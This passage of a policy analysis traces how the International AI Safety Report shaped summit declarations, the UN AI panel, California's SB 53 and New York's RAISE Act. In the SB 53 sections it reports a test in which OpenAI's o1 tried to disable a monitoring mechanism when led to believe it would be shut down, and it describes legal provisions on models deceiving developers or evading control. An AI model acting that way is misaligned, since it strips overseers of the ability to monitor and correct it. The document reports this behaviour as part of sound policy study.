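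Brookings researchers who attended described the summit as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". India had opened it to 300,000 people, and much of the discussion was about how countries could adopt AI without depending too heavily on foreign suppliers. The researchers also reported that participants in New Delhi still discussed safety, especially the difficulty of testing models that are too capable for existing tests. Officials may have learned about this problem from the 2026 edition or from Bengio's presentation. That would be conceptual use, but a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI would not reflect it.

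### The American decision on the 2026 edition

The United States supported the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one. Bengio confirmed the decision when the new edition came out, saying that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put the country's name to the final version. He added that the wider the international consensus on AI, the better. The US Department of Commerce, which the 2025 edition names, did not respond to a request for comment, so there is no official American explanation for the decision.

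Officials may have objected to something in the text. They had read drafts, and the edition described several risks as better established than a year before. But they never publicly identified a passage they disagreed with, and the rules for earlier editions allowed a panel member to record a narrow disagreement without withdrawing.

The administration may instead have been avoiding international bodies in general. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the US totally rejected global governance of AI. Yet the administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration two weeks after declining to back the Report. Brookings suggests that Washington may accept international cooperation if it is voluntary and creates no new governing bodies. The Report seems to meet those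 conditions, because it binds nobody and makes no recommendations. Given what Vance had said in Paris, its emphasis on risk may have been the obstacle, but this is a guess, because officials have not explained their motives.

The lack of US government support for the latest edition has little practical effect, because a government does little when it backs the Report. American researchers still contributed to it, and American legislators can still cite it. But those legislators can no longer say that their government supports the latest edition, and an opponent of an AI bill can point this out.

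The organisers in New Delhi may have left out the Report in 2026 to secure an American signature. The order of events fits, and no published document rules it out, but there is no evidence that anyone asked for the omission. The 2025 Paris statement also left out the Report, at a time when the US had supported the then-current edition, and the US still refused to sign.

### Who signed and what they signed

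| Text | Governments and organisations | Wording on the Report | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley chair's statement, November 2023 | 30 | "agreed to support the development of" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, May 2024 | 11 | "guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 28 | "note the publication" | Yes | Yes | No |
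| Paris statement, February 2025 | 60 | None | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 92 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For Bletchley, the table counts the governments that the chair listed as represented, since nobody signed the statement.

The smallest group of signatories agreed on the strongest wording, and the texts signed by the two largest groups did not mention the Report. This would be expected if each additional government might raise another objection. The two Seoul texts are the best evidence for this, because they came from the same summit within two days and the one with more signatories had weaker wording.

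The host also matters. The UK, which commissioned the Report and had good reason to want it mentioned, chaired the Bletchley summit and co-chaired the Seoul summit with South Korea. The mentions stopped once France and India were in charge of the drafting. Bletchley supports this explanation, since 30 governments, including China's, were reportedly willing to support the Report when the British were writing the statement. However, the number of signatories doubled at Paris just as the host changed, so it is impossible to tell from the texts which change mattered more. Switzerland, which will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, attended Bletchley but has no special stake in the Report.

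### The United Nations creates its own panel

The UK government promised at Bletchley that the Report's analysis would inform the UN's advisory body on AI, a group of experts that Secretary-General António Guterres had convened a week earlier. The advisory body called for regular, independent expert assessments of AI in its interim report of December 2023, and recommended an international scientific panel in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. UN member states agreed to create one the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. The General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325.

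The advisory body more likely took the idea of regular assessments from the IPCC than from the announcement of the Report at Bletchley. It listed the IPCC among the precedents for its panel, and the IPCC also inspired the Report's rules. The idea cannot have come from the Report itself, because the body first called for such assessments five months before the interim edition came out.

The resemblance between the UN panel's mandate and that of the International AI Safety Report is poor evidence of borrowing. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's task as "synthesizing and analysing existing research" in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The International AI Safety Report works under much the same limits. However, the IPCC has long described its work as policy-relevant and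 not policy-prescriptive, and the UN's wording is closer to that phrase than to anything in the Bletchley statement. In its account of its origins, the panel credits the Global Digital Compact and the advisory body, and does not mention the International AI Safety Report.

The General Assembly appoints the UN panel's 40 members for three years, whereas Bengio has the final say on who writes the Report. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. UN University staff help with drafting and answer to the panel on content, while the UN's digital technology office coordinates the secretariat. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, have contributed money or other support. The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI.

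### What the panel took from the Report

The panel first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. Its members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They had about three months to cover topics ranging from farming to chatbots that encourage delusions. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report had come out the month before they started, so it was an obvious source for them to use.

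In the United Nations report, the panel cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report for the claim that new training techniques, and the use of more computing power when a model answers a question, are driving progress in AI. It cites the same edition for the fact that several AI systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It cites the Report's first Key Update on the possibility that advanced models could help private actors develop biological weapons.

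Most of these citations treat the Report as a reference work. The Olympiad results are available elsewhere, and the panel's description of AI progress would be the same without that footnote. A more important citation of the 2026 edition supports the panel's argument that, without rigorous, independent testing of the kind required of drugs and aircraft, assurance that AI models are safe "largely depends on developer goodwill". This is close to an argument for regulation, and the 2026 edition is the panel's only source for it.

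The clearest borrowing from the Report is uncited. The panel writes in its executive summary that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", which is the Report's own phrase, used with the same meaning. After discussing the difficulties of testing AI models, the panel concludes that the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable". The panel's members were also using the 2026 edition for other purposes. The case that the Report influenced the panel's text is therefore much stronger than the case for any of the summit declarations.

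It is less clear whether the phrase came from the document or from a person. Bengio has a leading role in both projects, and Hoda Heidari, another panel member, is also listed as an author of the 2025 edition. Either of them could have brought the phrase to the panel without anyone consulting the Report. For most purposes this makes little difference, since Bengio had spent more than two years on the Report and the idea had become one of its main themes. But the agreement between the two bodies is not independent confirmation, because a government that cites both on the evidence dilemma is partly relying on Bengio in each case.

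The panel's reference list also shows the problems with counting citations. It includes the 2026 edition twice, once linked to the Report's website and once to a preprint. A database could count these entries as two citations of one work or as one citation each of two works, and it would miss the evidence dilemma.

### Competition between the two reports

Guterres called the panel "the first global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), in which Bengio took part. At the launch, he told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know," UN News (2026) reported. Many of the same warnings had appeared in the Report 17 months earlier.

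In its preliminary report, the panel argues more carefully for its own importance. It describes other expert assessments as valuable but limited by geography, subject or "lack of continuity", and calls itself the only standing UN body with a mandate to assess AI regularly. Some of this criticism applies to the Report, since it involves a limited group of countries and its 2026 edition is narrower in scope. The point about continuity is less persuasive, because the Report already had three editions and two updates by the time the panel produced anything, and the panel used the latest of them.

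The UN panel's main advantage over the Report is its guaranteed audience. The General Assembly requires the panel to present its annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to all 193 member states that was first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Report, whereas, is published before a summit and depends on the host to include it, which neither France nor India did in the final declaration. In Paris, governments also signalled a preference for the planned UN panel by naming it and calling for "complementarity and avoiding duplication" in AI governance.

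This advantage may not last. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), notes that the panel has a three-year remit but that the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue. That session will take place in New York in May 2027, and Mila expects the panel's next annual report to inform it. In the UN's consultations, governments put help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. If the panel follows the governments' priorities, it will have less space for the risks that the Report covers in depth, and the two will compete less.

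So far, the two reports mostly reinforce each other. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in July 2026 in which participants saw views of AI risk converging across international forums and attributed this partly to the two reports. Both reports raise concerns about jobs, biological threats and people's autonomy, and both find that developers' methods for measuring and reducing risks before release are inadequate. The discussion is some evidence of conceptual use, but it consists of anonymous remarks at a single meeting, and two reports with the same chair would be likely to agree anyway.

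The UN panel may also make the Report's influence harder to see. A diplomat arguing for independent testing can now quote the line about developer goodwill from a UN document, which carries more weight at the UN than one commissioned by the British government. The speech would then cite only the UN, even though the argument would rest on the Report's 2026 edition.

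## California's frontier AI law, SB 53

Lawmakers in California also got much of the Report's content second-hand, from a document that had more influence in their own state. On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It was the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Since 1 January 2026, the largest developers have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every developer of a frontier model must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

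The drafts, staff analyses and lobbyists' letters behind SB 53 are public, so readers can trace individual provisions from one text to the next. An Assembly committee's staff cited the Report repeatedly while the committee was considering the bill, but the law's findings and the duties it places on developers do not mention the Report.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had already tried to regulate frontier models. In February 2024, three months before the Report's interim edition, he introduced SB 1047, which went much further. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of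 critical harm. A new state board would have overseen the rules, and fines could have reached 30% of the cost of the computing used in training, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He also wanted any California law to be based on "empirical evidence and science", and gave as examples guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and risk analyses by state agencies. He did not mention the Report, although the interim edition had come out four months earlier.

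After the veto, any new bill would have to persuade Governor Newsom that it was well grounded in evidence. He also asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to advise the state on guardrails for AI. Their working group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). The final report favoured publication of safety information, protection for whistleblowers, independent testing and incident reporting, but did not endorse any particular bill.

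Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, three weeks before the Report's 2025 edition came out. The version that the Senate passed by 37 votes to 0 in May dealt with whistleblowers and a planned public computing cluster called CalCompute. On 8 July, three weeks after the final California Report came out, Wiener added requirements for developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. These requirements could therefore have drawn on either document.

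### How Assembly staff used the Report

The Report appears on the first page of the staff analysis for the committee's 16 July hearing. Staff wrote that critics considered the evidence too limited to justify regulation, and staff responded with the Report's account of the evidence dilemma. This is close to what Boswell calls the substantiating function of expert knowledge.

The quotation is an odd choice for a rebuttal because half of it, the warning about acting too early, supports the critics. It helps the case for SB 53 only if the bill would do little harm should the risks turn out to be small. Staff seem to have seen this, since they then stressed that the bill took a "light-touch approach" and prescribed no particular safety standards.

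Committee staff also wrote that Newsom, in vetoing SB 1047, had emphasised the importance of addressing "the evidence dilemma". Newsom had not used the phrase, and the edition of the Report that made it prominent came out four months after his veto. Staff were using the Report's idea to describe an earlier disagreement. This is conceptual use, though only in how one committee explained a bill's history to its members.

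Most of the other citations are in the background section. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took its definitions of AI agents and artificial general intelligence from the 2025 edition, citing page numbers. It also cited the edition's projection that by 2026 some models would be trained with about 100 times as much computing power as models used in 2023. It cited other pages to support statements about cyberattacks and about models that evade human oversight. Staff incorrectly wrote that frontier models are "also known as" general-purpose AI, a term the Report uses for a much wider group of systems.

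Staff credited the Report with dividing risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but they seem to have copied their description of these categories from the California Report. Both texts describe loss of control as cases where models "operate in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer", and both list the same seven systemic risks in the same order. Both also refer to "foundation models", the California Report's usual term, where the Report would use "general-purpose AI". The page numbers show that someone had access to the 2025 edition, and the passage on AI agents must have come from that edition or another source, because the California Report does not contain it. Staff apparently found it easier to adapt the California Report's summary of the categories, which was already written for Californian policymakers.

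Eight footnotes clearly cite the Report. A ninth probably does too. It cites page 123 of "Id.", meaning the source just cited, but that source is a one-sentence statement on extinction risk and has no page 123.

Staff did not cite the Report when they described what the bill would do. They relied on the California Report, and quoted it at length, for the bill's scope, transparency rules, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and proposed audits. They wrote that SB 53 "seeks to implement the recommendations" of the working group. They also noted that a proposed revenue threshold of $100 million had appeared in a proposal that the AI company Anthropic published nine days before the hearing. Since they credited such a recent source, they would probably have credited the Report too if they had known that a provision was based on it.

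Lobbyists also treated the California Report as the main authority. The sponsors matched the bill's provisions to four of the working group's recommendations. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill unless it was amended, replied that SB 53 departed from the group's findings, especially on its scope.

### The argument without the name

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) prepared a shorter analysis in September, when the amended bill returned to the Senate. It describes the same dispute over timing, in which some people fear that early regulation will stifle innovation and others warn that waiting for undeniable evidence "may leave society unable to respond". That wording is close to the Report's phrase "leave society unprepared", but the analysis does not name the Report.

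Senate staff probably condensed the passage from the Assembly's analysis. It comes at the same point in both analyses, between an account of what frontier models might do and a summary of SB 1047. The Senate analysis also includes an outdated statement from Wiener's office that developers would report incidents to the Attorney General, although by then the bill had them report to the Office of Emergency Services. Because so much of the text is reused, the passage is only weak evidence that anyone in the Senate had read the Report.

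Three Senate committees approved the bill between March and May, before it contained either the publication duty or the reporting duty, so what their staff read cannot explain how those duties came into the bill. On 13 September, senators accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### What the California Report took from the Report

Bommasani and colleagues named the Report about a dozen times, all in their introduction. They wrote that they "build directly upon" it to describe the state of AI, and praised it for recording where experts disagreed. They used its definition of artificial general intelligence, its list of what models could and could not yet do, its three groups of risks, and its judgement of the strength of the evidence for each group. They also used its explanation that recent progress came partly from using more computing power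 when a model answers a question. They used the Report's current name only for the definition of artificial general intelligence, and elsewhere called it the International Scientific Report.

The later chapters, which contain the recommendations on transparency, incident reporting and thresholds, do not mention the Report. For transparency, Bommasani and colleagues relied heavily on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which two of them had helped produce and which scored 14 developers. For incident reporting, they built on a 2023 recommendation that some of them had written, issued by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the US government.

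Seven contributors to the Report's 2025 edition also worked on the California Report. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer, Deborah Raji belonged to the writing group, Percy Liang and Dawn Song were senior advisers to the working group, and Jessica Newman, Arvind Narayanan and Bengio reviewed the draft. Ideas could easily have passed between the two projects, in either direction, without being cited.

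### How one phrase reached the law

The clearest trace of the Report in SB 53 is a list of three dangers: AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. In the 2025 edition, Bengio and his co-authors named these and large-scale labour market effects as risks for which evidence was still emerging. Bommasani and colleagues repeated all four in the California Report and credited the International AI Safety Report. Wiener's office then quoted "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control" in its statement supporting SB 53, but credited only the California Report and left out the labour market. The findings of the enacted law list the same three dangers in the same order, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

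| Text | How it describes the evidence or the risk | Source credited |
|---|---|---|
| The Report, January 2025 | Evidence "gradually emerging" | Its own review of research |
| California Report, June 2025 | "unclear but growing evidence" | The Report |
| Wiener's statement, July 2025 | "growing evidence" | California Report |
| Draft finding, July 2025 | "growing evidence" | None |
| Enacted finding, September 2025 | "there is concern" | None |

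The finding also attributes the dangers to "malicious uses and malfunctions", which are two of the Report's three groups of risks. The words are common, but together with the list and an intermediate document that names its source, they make it very likely that the wording came from the Report.

The enacted law kept the list but not the Report's own contribution, which was an assessment of how good the evidence was. Wiener's office dropped the word "unclear", which made the evidence seem stronger. By September, a statement that people were concerned had replaced the claim about evidence. This last change has no public explanation, but it may have been a concession to critics. The new wording is arguably more accurate than the July version, but it removed the part of the sentence that needed a scientific review to support it. The finding does not affect developers' obligations, because legislative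 findings impose no duties.

### The arguments about indirect influence

The best argument that the Report shaped SB 53 starts with the evidence dilemma. The Report described this problem but, because of its mandate, proposed no solution. Immediately after quoting the description, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that gaps in the evidence "motivate our exploration of evidence-generating mechanisms", such as public transparency, access for outside researchers and incident reporting. The working group proposed these mechanisms as a solution, and two of the three became the main duties in SB 53.

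The second step, from the California Report to the law, is well documented. The duties appeared in the bill three weeks after the working group finished. In the AGORA copy of the law, one finding repeats a sentence from the California Report word for word, and two others name the working group or its report. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as adopting key elements of the California Report.

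On this account, the Report's influence would be easiest to see in Wiener's decision to leave out SB 1047's limits on what developers could release. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure instead. Someone who took the evidence dilemma seriously might have made that change, because disclosure produces evidence with relatively little burden.

However, the working group had other reasons to recommend disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues cited two other papers for the idea of policy that generates evidence, and all three leaders of the working group had co-written one of them. Several members had studied transparency for years. Newsom's veto of the stricter bill was also reason enough for Wiener to write a milder one. The California Report would very probably have made the same recommendations even if its introduction had relied on another survey of AI risks.

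The strongest objection is that SB 53's main duties were already in SB 1047, so Wiener did not need the Report to suggest them. At most, he needed help getting them past the governor. The California Report provided that help, and it drew some of its scientific authority from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. This symbolic use may have mattered politically. But nobody involved has said they would have acted differently without the International AI Safety Report, and the working group's members and the prestige of their universities might have given the California Report enough authority without it.

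A comparison of three provisions with their predecessors supports the sceptical view, although not equally in each case.

### The definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 applies to risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

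These correspond fairly well to the Report's categories of biological and chemical attacks, cyber offence and loss of control, but the combination is older than the Report. In October 2023, three days before the UK government announced it was commissioning the Report, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It defined the models of most concern partly by their ability to help non-experts make such weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. SB 1047 then set legal thresholds for a similar list of "critical harms", which included mass casualties from such weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

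An earlier version of SB 53 also defined "critical risk", which Wiener renamed "catastrophic risk" in July. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that renaming the term had not made its definition less vague.

The final definition excludes the risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. SB 1047 had contained a very similar exclusion in 2024, so the idea did not come from the California Report, though the report's advice may have prompted its return. Bommasani and colleagues had urged policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what people already face from tools such as search engines. The Chamber of Commerce then asked Wiener to align the bill with that advice, and the exclusion appeared after its letter.

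The Chamber's letter is a better explanation than the Report for several other changes. The Chamber objected that the July draft used overlapping terms, and the final text merged two of them. It also objected that ordinary software can "assist in a cyberattack", and the final text no longer mentions assistance with cyberattacks. Even this evidence is not conclusive, because other people may have made the same points in private.

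The Report almost certainly did not shape SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It contains no threshold for deaths or damage, and legislators did not use its ranking of the evidence to decide which risks to cover. SB 53 covers only dangers that the 2025 edition described as less certain than everyday harms such as scams. Legislators can reasonably give priority to rare disasters, but they had already made that choice in SB 1047.

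### Published safety frameworks

Under SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and protects its models from theft. The state does not decide what counts as adequate, but it can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework.

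AI companies had begun publishing such policies voluntarily in 2023. SB 1047 would have made the policies compulsory and required companies to publish redacted versions. The July draft of SB 53 used SB 1047's name for them, "safety and security protocol". In their section on safety practices, Bommasani and colleagues listed SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and companies' commitments at the Seoul summit as earlier efforts to make such practices public.

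The July draft came closer to the Report's categories than the final law does. It would have required developers to describe their tests for risks from "malfunctions, misuse, and foundation models evading the control" of their developers or users, a phrase the final law does not contain. The source of this wording is unclear. The Report treats loss of control as a type of malfunction, while the draft listed it separately, and engineers use "misuse" and "malfunction" without having read either report. If the source were clear, the phrase would have been important evidence of the Report's influence, because it appeared in an operative provision.

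The California Report's influence on this provision is easier to show, although legislators sometimes used it selectively. At the July hearing, committee staff quoted its doubts about measuring a model's importance by computing power alone, and Wiener agreed to add a revenue threshold of $100 million, later raised to $500 million. The report had recommended using computing power only as a first filter, but it had also called thresholds based on company size "generally undesirable" because small companies can build powerful models. It did accept that exemptions could help start-ups.

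Staff also cited the California Report when Wiener agreed to require annual outside audits from 2030. The audit requirement had the working group's support and the committee's agreement, but later versions of the bill dropped it, as successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. The final law only requires large developers to describe their use of outside assessors and to disclose how far they were involved in testing a model.

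SB 53 took its requirement to publish a framework from SB 1047, which had drawn it from company practice. The California Report probably helped Wiener revive the requirement in a form that Newsom would sign. The International AI Safety Report contributed at most by making the California Report's introduction more authoritative.

### Incident reporting

Developers must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

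- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The basic duty to report incidents was not new either. SB 1047 would have required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee made its recommendation even earlier, in 2023, and could draw on long experience in other fields. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to American systems for reporting aircraft incidents, vehicle defects and reactions to vaccines.

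One feature of SB 53 probably came from the California Report. Developers must report incidents, and members of the public may report them too. The report had recommended this combination of mandatory and voluntary reporting, citing research from Georgetown University on similar systems. Committee staff quoted the recommendation and wrote that the bill "strongly incorporates" it. Wiener's amendments came only three weeks after the recommendation. Staff also cited the report when they proposed an annual public summary of incidents with the names removed, which the final law includes.

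The Report more plausibly influenced the item on deception, since it discusses how models might undermine human oversight. Assembly staff cited eight pages of it on this subject, but the item was already in the bill they were analysing. The California Report covers the same behaviour with examples from companies' own tests and other research. In one example, OpenAI's o1 model tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism in 5% of cases when it was led to believe that its developers would shut it down for pursuing its goal. The California Report does not cite the International AI Safety Report for any of these examples.

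Of the three provisions, incident reporting is the most likely to reflect the Report's indirect influence, because the working group expressly presented it as a response to the evidence dilemma. Even so, the Report probably did not make the difference. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the California Report was the reason Wiener put incident reporting in SB 53, which may be too high given that it was also in SB 1047. Suppose also a 10% chance that the working group would not have recommended it without the Report. The chance that the Report made the difference is then 0.80 × 0.10, or 8%. Both figures are rough judgements, but the 10% would have to be much higher to change the conclusion, and some of the group's members had been recommending incident reporting since 2023.

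### The annual review

SB 53 gives California a reason to consult future editions of the Report. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must assess "recent evidence and developments" and recommend whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. The definitions should reflect scientific literature and national and international standards, according to the text in AGORA. The law does not require the department to consult the Report or the legislature to accept the department's recommendations.

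The review will probably cover the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which counts the computing used to train and modify a model but not the computing used to run it. Bommasani and colleagues relied on the Report to explain that models were improving partly because more computing was used to run them. They later listed this trend among the reasons to doubt thresholds based on training alone. If the department cites the Report in recommending a different measure, and legislators adopt that measure, the Report will have helped change which companies the law covers.

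## New York's RAISE Act and other US bills

New York became the second US state to regulate frontier models when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes had introduced it in March. In 2026, an amending law replaced the Act's text with language that closely follows California's SB 53. Large developers must comply from 1 January 2027, according to PRIA's *New York S 8828*.

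The sponsors quoted the Report in at least five press releases while campaigning for the Act and celebrating its signing. They did not mention it in the bill, nor does it appear in the amended Act's findings, definitions or duties.

### What the sponsors quoted

The first of these releases, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, came out on 12 June 2025, the day both houses passed the bill. Gounardes (2025) wrote that the Report had "recently warned" of large-scale labour market effects, "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and society losing control over general-purpose AI". The quotation is accurate. It keeps the British spelling of "labour" and the release links to the 2025 edition, so the sponsors' staff probably took it from the Report itself. The Californian documents shortened the phrase about society losing control to "loss of control".

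The list is older than the 2025 edition. It also appears in the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). What differs is the wording around it:

| Text | Before the list | After the list |
|---|---|---|
| Interim edition, May 2024 | These risks may come as capabilities advance | They "could emerge", but researchers debate how likely they are |
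| 2025 edition, January 2025 | Evidence is "gradually emerging" | Some experts think the risks are decades away, others a few years |
| Sponsors' release, June 2025 | "near-future AI systems may result in" | "among other potential risks to public safety" |

The words "may" and "potential" preserve some of the doubt, but "near-future" takes one side in a disagreement about timing that the 2025 edition left open. The sponsors also left out the assessment of the evidence. In the executive summary, Bengio and his co-authors reported broad agreement that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, and said that experts' views of the future risk ranged from implausible to likely. They added that many economists expected new jobs to offset some or even all of the job losses, and that it was unclear whether AI would help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. The sponsors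 could have written, at about the same length, that the Report found early evidence of these dangers and that experts disagreed about how soon they might arrive, but that would have been less useful in a campaign.

The reference to the labour market also fits poorly, because the RAISE Act does nothing about jobs. Senator Wiener's office had left that item out when it used the same list to support SB 53.

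The sponsors described the Report as "led by a panel of expert advisors", and in December they added that the advisors came from 30 countries. But the panel only comments on drafts. This minor mistake makes the Report sound more like a joint statement by governments than it is.

The same quotation appears in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, on AI-generated bioweapons, and in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, on Europe's new AI rules. The sponsors used it again in *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), their response to the signing of SB 53, and in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Staff evidently reused a background paragraph, so the five releases count as one piece of weak evidence.

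In the September and December releases, the sponsors also quoted the California Report's warning that the chance to set up effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely", but they identified the source only as a "recent report". California's legislators had done the reverse, naming the California Report in their law but not the international one. Each group may have preferred the source that would sound more authoritative in its own state.

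### Where the first bill came from

Bores introduced the Assembly bill on 5 March 2025, five weeks after the 2025 edition came out, so the Report could have influenced it. However, most of the bill had a more obvious source in SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom had vetoed. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) described the New York bill as inspired by SB 1047 and noted that both defined a frontier model by the same thresholds for computing power and cost. The New York bill's safety protocols, outside audits and 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents also had counterparts in SB 1047.

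A drafting error also suggests a link to California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Gounardes introduced on 27 March, defines "critical harm", but one clause on testing refers to "critical risk", which the bill never defines. An early version of California's SB 53 did define "critical risk", so the drafters may have copied the clause from California or from a source that both states used.

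These duties cannot have come from the California Report, because Bores introduced them before Newsom's working group had published even a draft. The case that the International AI Safety Report indirectly influenced the law is therefore weaker for New York than for California.

In a memo accompanying the bill, quoted in part by MultiState, Bores argued that AI companies need to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. He called this "the bare minimum that New Yorkers expect" and wrote that the bill was meant to reduce the chance that AI "kills us all". The quoted passages do not refer to the Report. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores compared the bill to New York's data security rules, under which the attorney general can take companies to court if they fall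 below a minimum standard. He argued that companies know their own best practices better than regulators do, but cut corners if nobody enforces them.

The March bill also covered models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. This provision appears to be newer. OpenAI had recently accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of using the technique to copy ChatGPT's abilities. That accusation better explains the provision than Bengio's opening note to the 2025 edition, which mentions DeepSeek only as evidence that advanced models were becoming cheaper to run.

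### What senators heard

The New York State Senate passed the RAISE Act on 12 June, the last day of its session. The official transcript, *Regular Session* (2025), records a vote of 58 to 1 and no debate. Senators had time for debate that day, since they questioned Gounardes at length about another of his bills, a loan to the small city of Dunkirk. Their silence on the RAISE Act suggests that few of them needed persuading by then.

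Gounardes briefly explained his vote, citing leading computer scientists, the heads of AI companies, and a *New York Times* article in which, by his account, Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government to require safety plans. He did not mention the Report, although his press release that day quoted it. The sponsors apparently used the Report more to persuade the public and the press than to persuade other senators.

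In his speech, the bill's sponsor also went well beyond the Report's findings, telling the chamber that AI was already "fully capable" of creating chemical and biological weapons. According to the 2025 edition, one AI system had sometimes outperformed experts with internet access at planning how to produce biological weapons, but making them would still take substantial additional resources and expertise.

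Opponents had already attacked the evidence for the bill in May, when several associations argued in R Street's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025) that the bill was premature, that it would make developers liable for "unpredictable or theoretical harms", and that its supporters had not shown it would make AI safer. The sponsors' quotation from the Report only partly answers these objections, because it shows that experts take the dangers seriously but not that safety plans and incident reports would reduce them. The 2025 edition's chapter on managing risk would have been more relevant, but it would have only partly helped the sponsors, since it describes the available techniques as "nascent" and says they all have limitations.

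After June, Hochul was the person the sponsors most needed to persuade. Several of their later releases quoted the Report and noted that the bill was awaiting her signature. The legislature did not formally send it to her until 9 December, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025). She signed it ten days later, but only after negotiating a much milder version. The quotation did not persuade her to accept the bill as passed, though it may have helped persuade her that New York needed some law.

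### Two additions to the testing duty

Between March and June, the sponsors added the provision that most plausibly reflects the Report. The March text required developers to describe how they would test whether a model could be misused, modified, combined with other software or used to create another model. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the version passed in June, which adds two items to this list: whether a model could "be executed with increased computational resources", and whether it could evade the control of its developer or user.

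The first addition concerns inference scaling, which means using more computing power when a trained model works on a problem. This can make a model more capable after its developer has finished testing it. Bengio's opening note to the 2025 edition is largely about this technique. He wrote that it had helped OpenAI's o3 model achieve its unexpectedly good results, and that such trends could have "profound implications for AI risks". The note is in the first few pages of the document that the sponsors linked to.

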